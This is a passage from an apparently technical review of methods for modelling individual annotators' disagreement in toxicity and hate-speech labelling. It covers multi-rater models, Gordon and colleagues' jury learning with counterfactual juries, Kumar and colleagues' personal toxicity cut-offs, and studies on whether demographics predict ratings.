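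In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) used the original two datasets and five more. On individual labels from the Gab corpus, a model that saw only the text had a macro F1 of 68.5 and a multi-task model had 70.5. On GoEmotions the scores were 68.6 and 68.3. The multi-task model beat the text-only model on four of the seven datasets, but the two used different pretrained encoders, so differences of this size could come from the encoder. The researchers had expected the multi-task model to do best of all the models they tested, because it devotes the most weights to each person, but it never did.

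### Disagreement as an estimate of uncertainty

A multi-rater model also predicts how divided people will be about a text. If n₁ heads predict "hateful" and n₀ predict "not hateful", Davani and colleagues measure the predicted disagreement by the variance of the predictions:

$$u = \frac{n_1\, n_0}{(n_1 + n_0)^2}$$

The value is 0 when all the heads agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. With 18 heads, a 17–1 split gives 0.05 and a 14–4 split gives 0.17. On the Gab corpus, the average was 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with a high value to human moderators instead of deciding on them automatically. A website that set the limit at 0.17, for instance, would refer every post on which at least four of the 18 heads differed from the rest.

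They compared this measure with two common estimates of a pooled model's uncertainty: the probability the model gives to its own answer, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times with random parts switched off and records how much the output varies. All three multi-rater designs tracked the raters' actual disagreement on the Gab posts more closely than either estimate. On GoEmotions, the multi-task model did so for every emotion except joy in the full data. Wang and Plank (2023) confirmed the advantage in *ACTOR*, using the Gab corpus and tweets about Brexit. Their multi-task model was about as good as the best pooled models at predicting the majority label and far better at predicting disagreement.

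Predicting disagreement may not require separate heads, however. Davani and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT model to predict it directly from the text. The model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the true values, about the same as those of the multi-label and multi-task models. One output is therefore enough for identifying contested posts, though separate heads are useful if a website's moderators also need to know who would object.

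The measure is better at exposing some mistakes than others. Its average was 0.199 for harmless posts that the model flagged, 0.141 for hateful posts it missed, 0.140 for hateful posts it caught and 0.040 for harmless posts it left alone. Davani and colleagues conclude that an uncertain "not hateful" is very likely to be a miss, and suggest that a website could treat such posts as hateful. The averages don't establish this, because harmless posts are much more common. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) count about 2,600 hateful posts in the corpus. The multi-task model has a recall of 60%, so it misses about 1,040 of them. It correctly leaves about 23,900 harmless posts alone. If it were uncertain about half of the misses and only 5% of those harmless posts, the uncertain group would contain 520 hateful posts and about 1,200 harmless ones. Human reviewers would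 tell them apart, but automatic removal would take down the harmless posts too.

Some errors also came with near-unanimous predictions. The heads share one encoder, so if BERT represents a post poorly, all 18 can be wrong together. Conversely, if the raters split 10–8 and every head predicted its rater's label correctly, the variance would be close to its maximum.

### The majority vote at the end

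If nobody reviews the post, the majority of the heads decides. Seven accurate predictions of "hateful" then have no effect if the other 11 heads predict "not hateful", so the design keeps minority views through training but overrules them in the last step. Davani and colleagues say that developers could use a different aggregation rule, but they test only this one. They also mention, but don't test, adapting one model to the values of different places by choosing which heads to follow.

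To deal with raters who have few labels, they propose keeping only the heads that perform best during validation. This could make the majority-rule problem worse if the heads are tested against the majority label, because a head that perfectly reproduced a dissenting rater's labels would fail. It would pass if it were tested against that rater's own labels. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that weighting the heads to predict the majority label better may push out the raters who disagree with it.

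### Raters with few labels and people with none

With large crowds of raters, labels are scarcer than computation, because each head learns from only one person's answers. Davani and colleagues expected that training separate heads for large crowds would take too much computation, and mention a Jigsaw dataset with more than 8,000 raters. But a head with two outputs has only about 1,500 weights, so 8,000 heads would add about 12 million weights to BERT's 110 million.

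Wang and Plank reduced the number of labels needed by choosing which ones to collect. They train the model on a small batch, find the posts on which its heads are jointly least certain, have raters label those, and repeat. With about 30% of the labels, the model performed nearly as well as with all of them. In one case, it reached an F1 of 52.3 on the majority label, compared with 55.8 with the full set. The method requires the same raters to stay available throughout.

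Another option is to give each group of like-minded raters its own head, which Davani and colleagues proposed and Belay and colleagues tested. Belay and colleagues measured how often each pair of raters agreed on texts both had labelled, sorted the raters into three groups (five in one dataset) by a standard clustering method, and took a majority vote within each group. Of their 40 datasets in 18 languages, 15 had enough raters for this. In the multi-task design, group heads scored higher than individual heads on 11 of the 15 and lower on four. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, where one of the 11 raters had supplied 46% of the labels and another 4%, F1 was 25.1 with individual heads and 62.5 with group heads. On hate speech in Igbo, it fell from 88.2 with individual heads to 84.0 with group heads. For the two English datasets, they took the individual-head scores from earlier papers, so those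 comparisons are less reliable. All the scores measure agreement with the overall majority, and labels outvoted within a group are left out of the training data, so the results don't establish whether grouping serves dissenters better than a pooled model does.

Most later work has replaced heads with rater vectors. The model has one output layer for everyone and receives the rater's vector along with the text. For a person with few labels, it therefore has far fewer numbers to learn and can learn the rest from other people's labels. Sarumi and colleagues add the vector to the input as if it were an extra word. On the Gab corpus, this raised macro F1 on individual labels from 68.5 to 76.5 with the same encoder, and it beat the text-only model on all seven datasets. On most of them, the gains from more labels per rater levelled off after a couple of hundred. The jury method also uses rater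 vectors.

The point at which a rater's vector enters the model limits which differences between raters the model can represent. Mokhberian and colleagues add the vector to BERT's summary of the text just before the output layer. If that layer is linear, as their description suggests, the vector raises or lowers a rater's score by the same amount for every text. The model can then represent strict and lenient raters, but not two raters who object to different things. A vector that enters with the words avoids this restriction because it can interact with them inside the encoder.

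Heads and vectors don't help with a new rater, who has no trained head or learned vector. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested vectors on both known and new raters. For known raters, vectors raised accuracy from 63.0% to 70.0% on GoEmotions and from 47.1% to as much as 64.6% on a sentiment dataset. For raters absent from training, the best version with vectors did no better than the text-only model on GoEmotions (62.0% against 62.9%) and did worse on sentiment (40.8% against 43.9%). Wang and Plank leave open whether their model's estimates of disagreement would hold for a different pool of raters.

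A language model can represent a rater through examples in its prompt, without any weights trained for that rater. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted individual raters' labels on tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm. Two teams put examples of a rater's earlier labels into the prompt. One of them, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), used ten examples per rater and report in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that this predicts individual labels effectively. The prompt could also contain ten labels from a new rater, whereas a model with a separate output for each rater would need further training to use them.

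## Predicting every rater and choosing a jury

If a multi-rater model decides by a vote of every rater in the dataset, the outcome depends on who signed up for the labelling work. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the developer or moderator who uses the classifier choose which kinds of raters count. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian members. The model then predicts how raters who fit that description would judge a new comment, and bases its verdict only on those predictions.

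The idea came out of work on a toxicity classifier. In VentureBeat's *Stanford researchers propose jury learning as a way to mitigate bias*, Gordon recalls that when the team simulated re-collecting a popular dataset with different raters, about 40% of the labels flipped. Gordon concludes that developers should choose their raters deliberately. For example, people without children may be the wrong raters to decide what a parenting forum can discuss.

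### From a comment to a verdict

Predicting a rater's judgement resembles predicting whether a viewer will like a film, except that a film service can usually look up what other viewers thought of the same film. Nobody has rated a new comment, so the prediction has to start from its text. Gordon and colleagues therefore joined a text encoder to a recommender system:

1. BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets, turns the comment into a vector.
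2. The model looks up the rater's vector and the vectors for the groups the rater reported belonging to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. Each has 32 numbers.
3. It joins these vectors end to end and passes the result through a Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems.
4. The output is one number, the rating the model expects from that person on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

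The "cross" layers in step 3 multiply the inputs by one another. If **x**₀ is the joined list and **x**ₗ the output of layer l, the next layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_0 \odot (W_l\, x_l + b_l) + x_l$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and W and b are learned weights. Numbers describing the text thus multiply numbers describing the rater, and the model can learn that one rater minds profanity while another minds insults to religion.

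Training minimises the squared error on each individual rating. Each group vector is trained on ratings from everyone in the group, which helps with raters who have given few ratings, and the rater's own vector captures how that person differs from the group. The data come from a 2021 survey by Kumar and colleagues and cover 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, by 17,280 raters, or about 31 ratings per rater.

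Once the model is trained, the user specifies the characteristics of 12 jurors, the usual size of an American trial jury. For a parenting forum, Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) suggests a jury with eight parents, equal numbers of women and men, and a range of education. The program draws 100 juries at random from the raters who fit, averages the 12 predicted ratings in each, and returns the median of the 100 averages. In the toxicity experiments, a comment counts as toxic if this median is at least 1 ("slightly toxic").

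Taking the median limits the damage from a few bad predictions. If five juries had averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.6, the median would be 1.1, however high the last average was. Gordon and colleagues point out that the median offers little protection when the model errs in the same direction about most jurors. The user also sees what share of the juries called the comment toxic, here three out of five. This share indicates how much the verdict depends on which raters the program drew, but not how closely the predictions match what those raters would have said.

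With 100 juries, the median is usually close to the average prediction for the chosen mix of people, so a group with a third of the seats carries about a third of the weight in the final score. Someone who dissents from their own group still has little influence, because other members fill that seat in most of the juries. Averaging, unlike voting, can also let a minority of jurors outweigh the majority. If four jurors rate a comment at 3 and eight rate it at 0.1, the average is 1.07 and the comment counts as toxic, although two-thirds of the jury consider it harmless.

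### Accuracy for individual raters

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. The pooled baseline, BERTweet trained on the comments' combined ratings, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model that received raters' groups but not their identities missed by 0.81, and the full model by 0.61.

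| Mean absolute error for | Pooled model | Jury model |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian raters | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black raters | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic raters | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White raters | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The pooled model's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters, the group it predicted best of the four racial groups. The jury model's error differed by 5% between the same two groups. This is the paper's most important result on whether pooling serves some people worse than others.

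Less than a third of the overall improvement came from group membership. The rest came from also giving the model the rater's identity, so a person's own past ratings improved its predictions much more than their race, gender and politics did. As with separate heads, part of that gain probably reflects how strict each rater is.

Other researchers using the same data have had trouble matching 0.61. Deng and colleagues note that the public version of the dataset lacks rater identifiers, so they had to obtain the complete version. As a substitute for identifiers, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, gave each distinct set of survey answers its own number and added it to their language model's input. Their model did better than Gordon's when both used demographics alone (0.77 against 0.81), but much worse when both used identifiers as well (0.80 against 0.61), perhaps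 because a language model gets little from an arbitrary number. Their best result, 0.69, used demographics and survey answers about raters' experience of the internet, but no identifiers. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) also reached 0.69 by giving a language model raters' demographics, survey answers and earlier ratings.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) rebuilt jury learning with a newer encoder and compared it with five other models on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse at predicting individual ratings on the toxicity data. Only 40% of raters in their split of that dataset appeared in both the training and test sets, and jury learning has no trained vector for a new person. This can't fully explain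 the result, because the other models faced the same split. When they averaged each model's predictions for a comment before scoring them, jury learning performed about as well on toxicity as their own model.

Gordon's test was more favourable to methods that use rater identity. It held out fewer than 5% of the comments, so nearly every rater would still have had most of their ratings in the training data. This split suits the purpose, because jurors always come from the dataset, but the 0.61 figure is little evidence of how well the method predicts people outside it.

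### Accuracy for whole juries

An error of 0.61 is large when only one point on the scale separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". But a verdict depends on an average, so some individual errors cancel out. Gordon and colleagues took 550 comments that ten people had rated and treated each set of ten as a jury. The average of the ten predictions differed from the average of the ten real ratings by 0.27. If the errors for different jurors were unrelated, averaging ten of them should reduce the error from 0.61 to roughly 0.19. The higher figure suggests that some errors are shared across the jury, and larger juries or repeated sampling would not remove those.

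The pooled model's error on combined ratings was 0.41. Gordon and colleagues say the jury model did better because ten people are few enough for their identities to matter, and only the jury model takes account of who they are. The comparison may overstate the jury model's advantage, though, because the paper gives the 0.41 for "aggregate test labels", and most comments in the dataset have only five ratings. An average of five ratings varies more than an average of ten, so it is harder to predict.

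The 550 juries were also groups of people who happened to rate the same comment. Nobody assembled 12 real people to match a chosen specification and compared their verdict with the predicted one, which would be the most direct test of the method as developers would use it.

### Which jury would decide otherwise

Because the model can predict any jury's verdict, it can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse one. Gordon and colleagues call the result a counterfactual jury. Let p_k be the number of seats group k has now, p*_k the number it would have on the new jury, and s_k the rating the model predicts for the group. If the present verdict is "not toxic", the program solves

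$$\min_{p^*} \sum_k (p_k - p^*_k)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k p^*_k = 12 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{12}\sum_k p^*_k\, s_k > 1$$

with every p*_k a whole number of at least zero. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for one group and 1.5 for another, and the first has eight seats and the second four. The jury's score is

(8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.5) / 12 = 0.9,

so the comment stays up. Moving one seat to the second group raises the score to 0.975, still below the threshold. Moving two seats makes the split 6 to 6 and gives

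(6 × 0.6 + 6 × 1.5) / 12 = 1.05,

and the verdict flips. A person whose comment a website has removed could use such a calculation to see whether the decision rested on one or two seats or would have survived almost any change of jury. Sometimes no counterfactual exists. If the predictions were 0.6 and 0.9, even a jury drawn entirely from the second group would leave the comment up.

Because the formula squares each change, it favours several small changes over one large one. Moving two seats from one group to another counts as 2² + 2² = 8, while taking one seat from each of two groups and giving one to each of two others counts as 4. When k stands for a group, the calculation also reduces the group to a single score. An average of 1.5 could mean that everyone in the group finds the comment mildly toxic or that half are outraged and half indifferent, and the counterfactual jury would be the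 same in both cases.

### What moderators chose

To find out what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all on Discord, and paid each $40 for a survey of 30 to 45 minutes. The survey described a hypothetical social media company that was considering automated moderation. Participants saw sample comments and filled 12 jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 juries because two participants had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

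On average, 74% of each comment's raters in the toxicity dataset were White. The share of non-White members on the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as high as in the dataset, or about nine of the 12 seats. The share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high, though the dataset's share was very small. Thirteen of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness as an aim, and ten said they had prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

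The researchers then ran these juries on the test comments. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the pooled classifier's, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators. The verdicts that changed tended to be on more contested comments, where two raters picked at random disagreed 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the others. The model also predicted the chosen jurors' individual ratings with an error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the pooled classifier.

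The choice of jurors doesn't account for the whole 13.6%, because the comparison replaces the pooled classifier with the jury model as well as the dataset's mix of raters with the moderators' mix. A jury with the dataset's mix would also have disagreed with the pooled classifier on some comments. Subtracting that rate would isolate the effect of the jury's composition, but the paper doesn't report it.

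The participants didn't have to answer to a community for their decisions or live with the results. All who gave their age were under 35, and 12 of the 18 were White. The study shows that people who are asked to think about representation choose juries whose makeup differs from the dataset's, but not what a company would choose under commercial or political pressure. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI researchers develop new algorithm for more inclusive content moderation* (October 2022) reported that the team hoped to deploy the system on platforms such as Reddit and Discord.

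### Who assigns the seats

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can remove women from a jury as well as add them, and that selecting racist jurors will produce a racist classifier. They argue that every classifier already has an implicit jury, the people who labelled its data, and that an explicit one gives people something to dispute. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let the public try out alternatives. They also suggest a procedure modelled on the Batson challenge, which lets parties in American courts object to the improper removal of a juror.

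Publication would help only if outsiders could force a change. The paper warns that companies could use juries to avoid taking a position on what they allow and to escape blame for individual decisions, and it insists that whoever deploys the classifier remains responsible. It also gives an invented example in which a site owner brings in community members to agree on a jury. The experiments did not test this process, because each moderator worked alone.

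Fleisig and colleagues argue that even a well-meaning person can't choose the right jurors without recognising which group a comment attacks, and that their own background may bias the choice. Gordon and colleagues allow the jury to vary with the subject, for example by reserving six seats for women when a post is tagged #metoo, but someone still has to write those rules, and many attacks have no tag. Fleisig and colleagues instead trained a second model to identify the targeted group, then predicted how its members would rate the comment. On 100 comments that they labelled by hand, this model's answer was exactly right 58% of the time and at least partly right 81% of the time. Combining it with their rating model reduced the error in predicting a targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59.

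This removes the moderator's discretion over individual comments, but giving the most say to the people a comment targets is still a political choice. There are good reasons for it, since those people bear the harm and often know the language of abuse best. But the rule gives less guidance when a comment sets two groups against each other, as Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls "jury pluralism" poorly named, because many people supply judgements but the system still produces a single output that may not represent the range of their opinions. Gordon and colleagues accept that many tasks require one decision, but their interface shows moderators the spread of verdicts and which jurors dissented.

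### Jurors who never took part

The people on these juries rated other comments, usually a few dozen, but did not read the one being judged. They can't explain the votes predicted for them, change their minds, decline to serve or talk to one another. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two features of a real jury, a group of voters and some way of selecting them, and left out deliberation. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a later paper on simulated courtrooms, has language models play jurors in controversial criminal cases and also leaves the discussion needed for a unanimous verdict out of its scope.

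The model has about 31 ratings from which to set a rater's 32 numbers, so it relies heavily on data from people who rate alike. Suppose Ines dissents on only one subject and has rated just two comments about it. The model will mostly predict what people who rate other subjects as she does would say, and the jury meant to include her dissent may not reflect it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender system may erase the views of unusual individuals and of people who belong to several small groups at once. The similar error rates across racial groups are reassuring about groups as a whole, but an average for 1,774 Black raters can hide large errors for a few of them. The researchers recommend reporting errors separately for each group and having the people concerned audit the model.

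A broader objection is that prediction should not replace participation, even when it is accurate. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants with generative AI and found that they aimed to cut costs and make data more diverse, but conflicted with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulated publics because real participation is slower, costs more and meets more resistance. Fleisig and colleagues see a risk of tokenism and recommend using predicted ratings to find comments that a community should be consulted about.

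These criticisms apply less strongly to jury learning than to the systems Agnew and colleagues had in mind, because each of its jurors corresponds to a real person whose ratings trained the model. A language model told to answer as, say, an older Black woman with a college degree does not correspond to any real person. Xu and colleagues measured how well such role-play matches real ratings, using four language models. The best of them, Llama-3.3-70B, had an error of 0.93 on toxicity, against 1.05 for a baseline that gave every comment the dataset's average rating. It did worse than that baseline on politeness (0.93 against 0.85) and on ratings of doctors' communication with patients (1.02 against 0.87). The researchers used some of these synthetic ratings as extra training data, with mixed results, and say that such ratings should never replace the judgements of real people.

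Checking a simulated rater against the pool of human raters can also reintroduce majority rule. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines a test of whether a language model could replace a human annotator, which measures how the replacement affects agreement in the pool. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a model that ignored the smaller group passed the test, while one that faithfully followed the smaller group rarely passed.

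Modelling real people also creates a privacy problem. Filling a jury seat by sexual orientation requires a record of each rater's orientation, and someone who obtained the data might link that record to a name. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters of this risk when collecting new data and leave technical protection to future work.

### From comments to language models, and back to people

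Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning only on toxic comments, though they expected it to suit other contested tasks, such as medical decisions and graphic design. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) extends the idea to language models. It proposes benchmarks in which each juror j₁ to jₙ scores a response y to a prompt x, and a chosen function w combines the scores:

$$w(x, y) = w\big(j_1(x,y), \ldots, j_n(x,y)\big)$$

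According to the paper, once the jury and the function are settled, alignment means maximising a reward, and existing training methods apply. This is a more demanding use of predicted jurors than moderation, because a moderation system judges comments that people have already written, whereas reinforcement learning would also favour new responses that score well only because the predictions are wrong. The roadmap says that human annotators would ideally validate the results.

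Some later juries consist entirely of invented raters. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses juries of 30 simulated annotators, drawn from three historical periods, whose moral priorities the researchers wrote by hand. According to the paper, the choices of a single-period jury therefore follow largely from how the researchers set it up. Such juries can test whether a procedure responds to different values, but they provide no evidence about what real people want.

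*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses predicted votes to decide when to call in real people. Moderators on Reddit usually decide cases alone, and in one earlier audit two moderators disagreed on 23% of the comments they both reviewed. Venire predicts how each member of a moderation team would vote and recommends a panel when the members are likely to disagree. Moderators then cast the votes themselves.

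The researchers simulated this process with the same toxicity dataset. One rater's judgement served as the first decision, and the program gave priority to cases where that judgement differed from the predicted majority. A second rater then voted, and a third broke any tie. Sending one in three cases to such panels made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, in which crowdworkers applied a real rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView, 60% of cases had to go to panels to achieve this. Consistency here means agreement with the majority of raters, so dissenters still lose most of the time. But the process shows the team disagreements that a single moderator's decision would have hidden, and several of the moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed expected such cases to lead them to revise their rules.

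## Tuning to a person or to a demographic group

A website can tailor comment filtering to each reader with a single toxicity classifier by changing only the score above which it hides a comment. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) tested such personal cut-offs in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, using the survey that later supplied the data for jury learning. They also tested one cut-off per demographic group, which would spare most readers from rating comments themselves.

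### What the survey found

The researchers recruited 17,280 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each of them $1 to rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants rated each comment's toxicity on a five-point scale, said whether they personally wanted to see it, and answered questions about their background and experience of the internet. Five people rated each comment, and they did not all agree on 85% of the comments. Ordinary posts would probably divide people less, because the researchers picked more comments of the kind that had split raters in a pilot.

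They then estimated how each trait changes the odds that a participant calls a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant:

| Participants who | Compared with those who | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| consider religion very important | consider it unimportant | 1.84 |
| identify as LGBTQ+ | do not | 1.64 |
| have been a target of toxic content | have not | 1.48 |
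| have an advanced degree | finished only high school | 1.37 |
| are parents | are not | 1.33 |
| are 18 to 24 | are 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| belong to a racial or ethnic minority | do not | 1.13 |
| have seen others become targets | have not | 0.78 |

Women did not differ significantly from men, nor conservatives from liberals.

Odds ratios look larger than the differences they describe. Suppose people who consider religion unimportant flag 20 comments in 100, odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.84 gives 0.46, so otherwise similar people who consider religion very important would flag about 32 in 100. The ratios also measure only how many comments a group flags, not which ones.

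### One score, many cut-offs

The scores came from Perspective, a service run by Jigsaw that gives any text a number from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic. The tuning never changes these scores. For each participant, it works as follows:

1. Take the Perspective score of each comment the participant rated, and note whether they wanted to see it.
2. Try every cut-off from 0 to 1, hiding the comments that score above it.
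3. Keep the cut-off with the highest F1, or set it to 1 if the participant wanted to see everything.

Kumar and colleagues ran the same search on everyone's pooled answers, to find the best common cut-off, and on each demographic group's answers.

| Cut-off set by | Precision | Accuracy | Reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.35 | 0.37 | – |
| Race | 0.36 | 0.36 | −2.7% |
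| Politics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0% |
| LGBTQ+ status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0% |
| Parenthood | 0.37 | 0.39 | +5.4% |
| Gender | 0.39 | 0.40 | +7.5% |
| Importance of religion | 0.40 | 0.41 | +10.8% |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.44 | +20.6% |
| Each person | 0.60 | 0.68 | +86% |

With a personal cut-off, 71.5% of participants had an accuracy above 0.37, the accuracy with the common cut-off. The paper concludes that personal tuning greatly improves accuracy and that tuning to a demographic group is a weak substitute.

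### How much of the gain is real

An accuracy of 0.37 is a low bar, because a website that hid nothing would probably have scored about 0.65. Kumar and colleagues do not report this figure, but one can calculate it roughly from the figures they do report. Suppose the common cut-off hides a share q of the comments. Its precision is 0.35, so it hides 0.35q rightly and 0.65q wrongly. It is right about 0.37 of all comments, so it rightly shows 0.37 − 0.35q. The comments that participants wanted to see are the ones it wrongly hides plus the ones it rightly shows:

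0.65q + (0.37 − 0.35q) = 0.37 + 0.30q.

The lowest of the best common cut-offs was 0.18, and about 91% of the sampled comments scored above it. With q = 0.91, participants wanted to see about 64% of comments, and the two published figures imply that this share was at most 66%.

The estimate could be too high, because the paper gives the same precision and accuracy for every cut-off between 0.18 and 0.49, and repeating the calculation at 0.49 would give only 57%. But another result supports the higher figure. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic, so hiding nothing would be right for 63% of those comments, and presumably for a larger share of the comments they considered harmless.

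Personal cut-offs are about 31 points more accurate than the common cut-off, but only about three points more accurate than hiding nothing. All the demographic cut-offs are less accurate than hiding nothing. Some of the 31 points come from participants who wanted to see everything. Their personal cut-off is set to 1 by rule and is always right, while the common cut-off hides about nine in ten of the comments they rated. If one participant in five were like this, they would account for 18 of the 31 points. The paper doesn't report how many there were, though 30% of participants said they would never remove a comment from a platform.

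The paper also describes no held-out comments for the personal cut-offs, so they were apparently scored on the same answers used to choose them. With about 20 answers per person, this can make a useless cut-off look helpful. For example, if someone wants 7 of 20 comments hidden and Perspective's scores are unrelated to their taste, hiding nothing is right 65% of the time. The cut-off that best fits those 20 answers is right about 69% of the time on average, but on the next 20 comments it would do no better than hiding nothing.

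The researchers also chose the personal cut-offs for F1, which lowers their accuracy. F1 doesn't count comments rightly left visible, so it can favour hiding far too much. For someone who wants 4 of 20 comments hidden, hiding everything has an F1 of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.20, while hiding nothing has an F1 of zero and an accuracy of 0.80. For 21.6% of participants, the best cut-off by F1 was 0, which hides every comment. Personal cut-offs chosen for accuracy would have had an accuracy above 0.68 on these comments, but a common cut-off chosen the same way would have reached about 0.65 or more. A fair test would choose both kinds of cut-off for accuracy and score them on new comments.

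### What a cut-off cannot change

Changing the cut-off changes how many comments a reader sees, but not how the classifier ranks them. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although everyone who rated it considered it harmless. It gave 0.48 to a comment in capitals that called Republicans clowns, although participants' average rating was 0.75 on the same scale. Any cut-off that hides the second comment therefore also hides the first.

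Kumar and colleagues examined the 200 comments on which Perspective's ratings differed most from the participants'. Of the 100 that Perspective rated too high, 82% contained profanity that participants did not find toxic. Of the 100 it rated too low, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. A reader who tolerates swearing but not misogyny therefore needs different scores, because a personal cut-off doesn't change how comments rank. For the same reason, a personal cut-off can't change which of two chatbot answers a reward model prefers.

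Websites that rely on Perspective will soon have to replace it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate. The method works with any classifier that produces a score, but readers' existing cut-offs will not carry over automatically, because another classifier may give a score of 0.6 to a very different comment.

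### Why group differences predict so little

Religion had the largest effect in the survey, but setting cut-offs by religion raised accuracy only from 0.37 to 0.41. These results are compatible because if one group flags 20% of comments and another flags 32%, the best guess for any single rating is "not toxic" in both groups. Inferring what one person thinks from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

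Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model that already has a separate output for each rater. They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the same survey and added a layer for each group between the text encoder and the raters' outputs. For gender, for example, all predictions for women passed through one layer and those for men through another. As a control, they randomly shuffled the raters among the groups, which kept the extra weights but removed any connection with real gender or age.

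| Macro F1 for | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Ages 25 to 34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, either for these groups or for groups defined by education or sexual orientation. The young adults' scores rose by a point with real groups, but they also rose with shuffled ones, so age does not explain the rise.

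This experiment has two weaknesses. It used one trait at a time, so it could not detect an effect specific to, say, young religious women. It also gave the model only about 22 ratings per person, which is not much data for training a separate output for each. If those outputs were poorly trained, the layer that feeds them may have had little chance to help.

### Profiles that work as name tags

A later experiment, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), dealt with both problems. It combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each rating, using the kind of output layer that reward models have. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text with an arbitrary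 number identifying the rater, or the text with both. They trained each version 30 times to distinguish small effects from chance.

For raters in the training data, the demographic profile improved predictions slightly on all five tasks, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the number gave no further gain. For raters absent from training, neither helped noticeably. The number couldn't help because the model had never seen it, but the profile should have helped if the model had learned how age or race relates to ratings.

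To find out what the model had learned instead, the researchers compared raters whose profile was unique with raters whose profile was common. The politeness data included 24 White women in their sixties with a college degree, for example, but only one Asian woman of the same age group and education. Including profiles greatly improved predictions for raters with unique profiles, but did not consistently improve them for raters with common ones. The model was mostly using the profile to identify individual raters, which let it connect a person's ratings in the test data with their ratings in the training data.

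This finding changes how to read other results that favour demographics, including some on the Kumar data. Fleisig and colleagues reached an error of 0.69 with both raters' demographics and their survey answers, compared with 0.79 with only one of the two and 0.88 with the text alone. But more than nine in ten of the distinct sets of answers were unique to one rater. They split the data by comment, so a rater could appear in both the training and test data, and the full profile could identify them.

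One of their smaller models is better evidence that shared traits matter. It used only the rater's race, the kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Its error was also 0.79, although each possible combination of these answers covered 31 raters on average. Some combinations covered far fewer, so part of the improvement may still come from the model recognising individual raters. A model given only the rater's gender had an error of 1.0, worse than the model with no rater information, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as some of the effects.

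### A contrary result

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from the 2023 experiment. They argue that single traits are too coarse and give their model each rater's whole profile, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. During training, the model pulls together the profile vectors of people who gave the same label to the same text and pushes apart those of people who disagreed.

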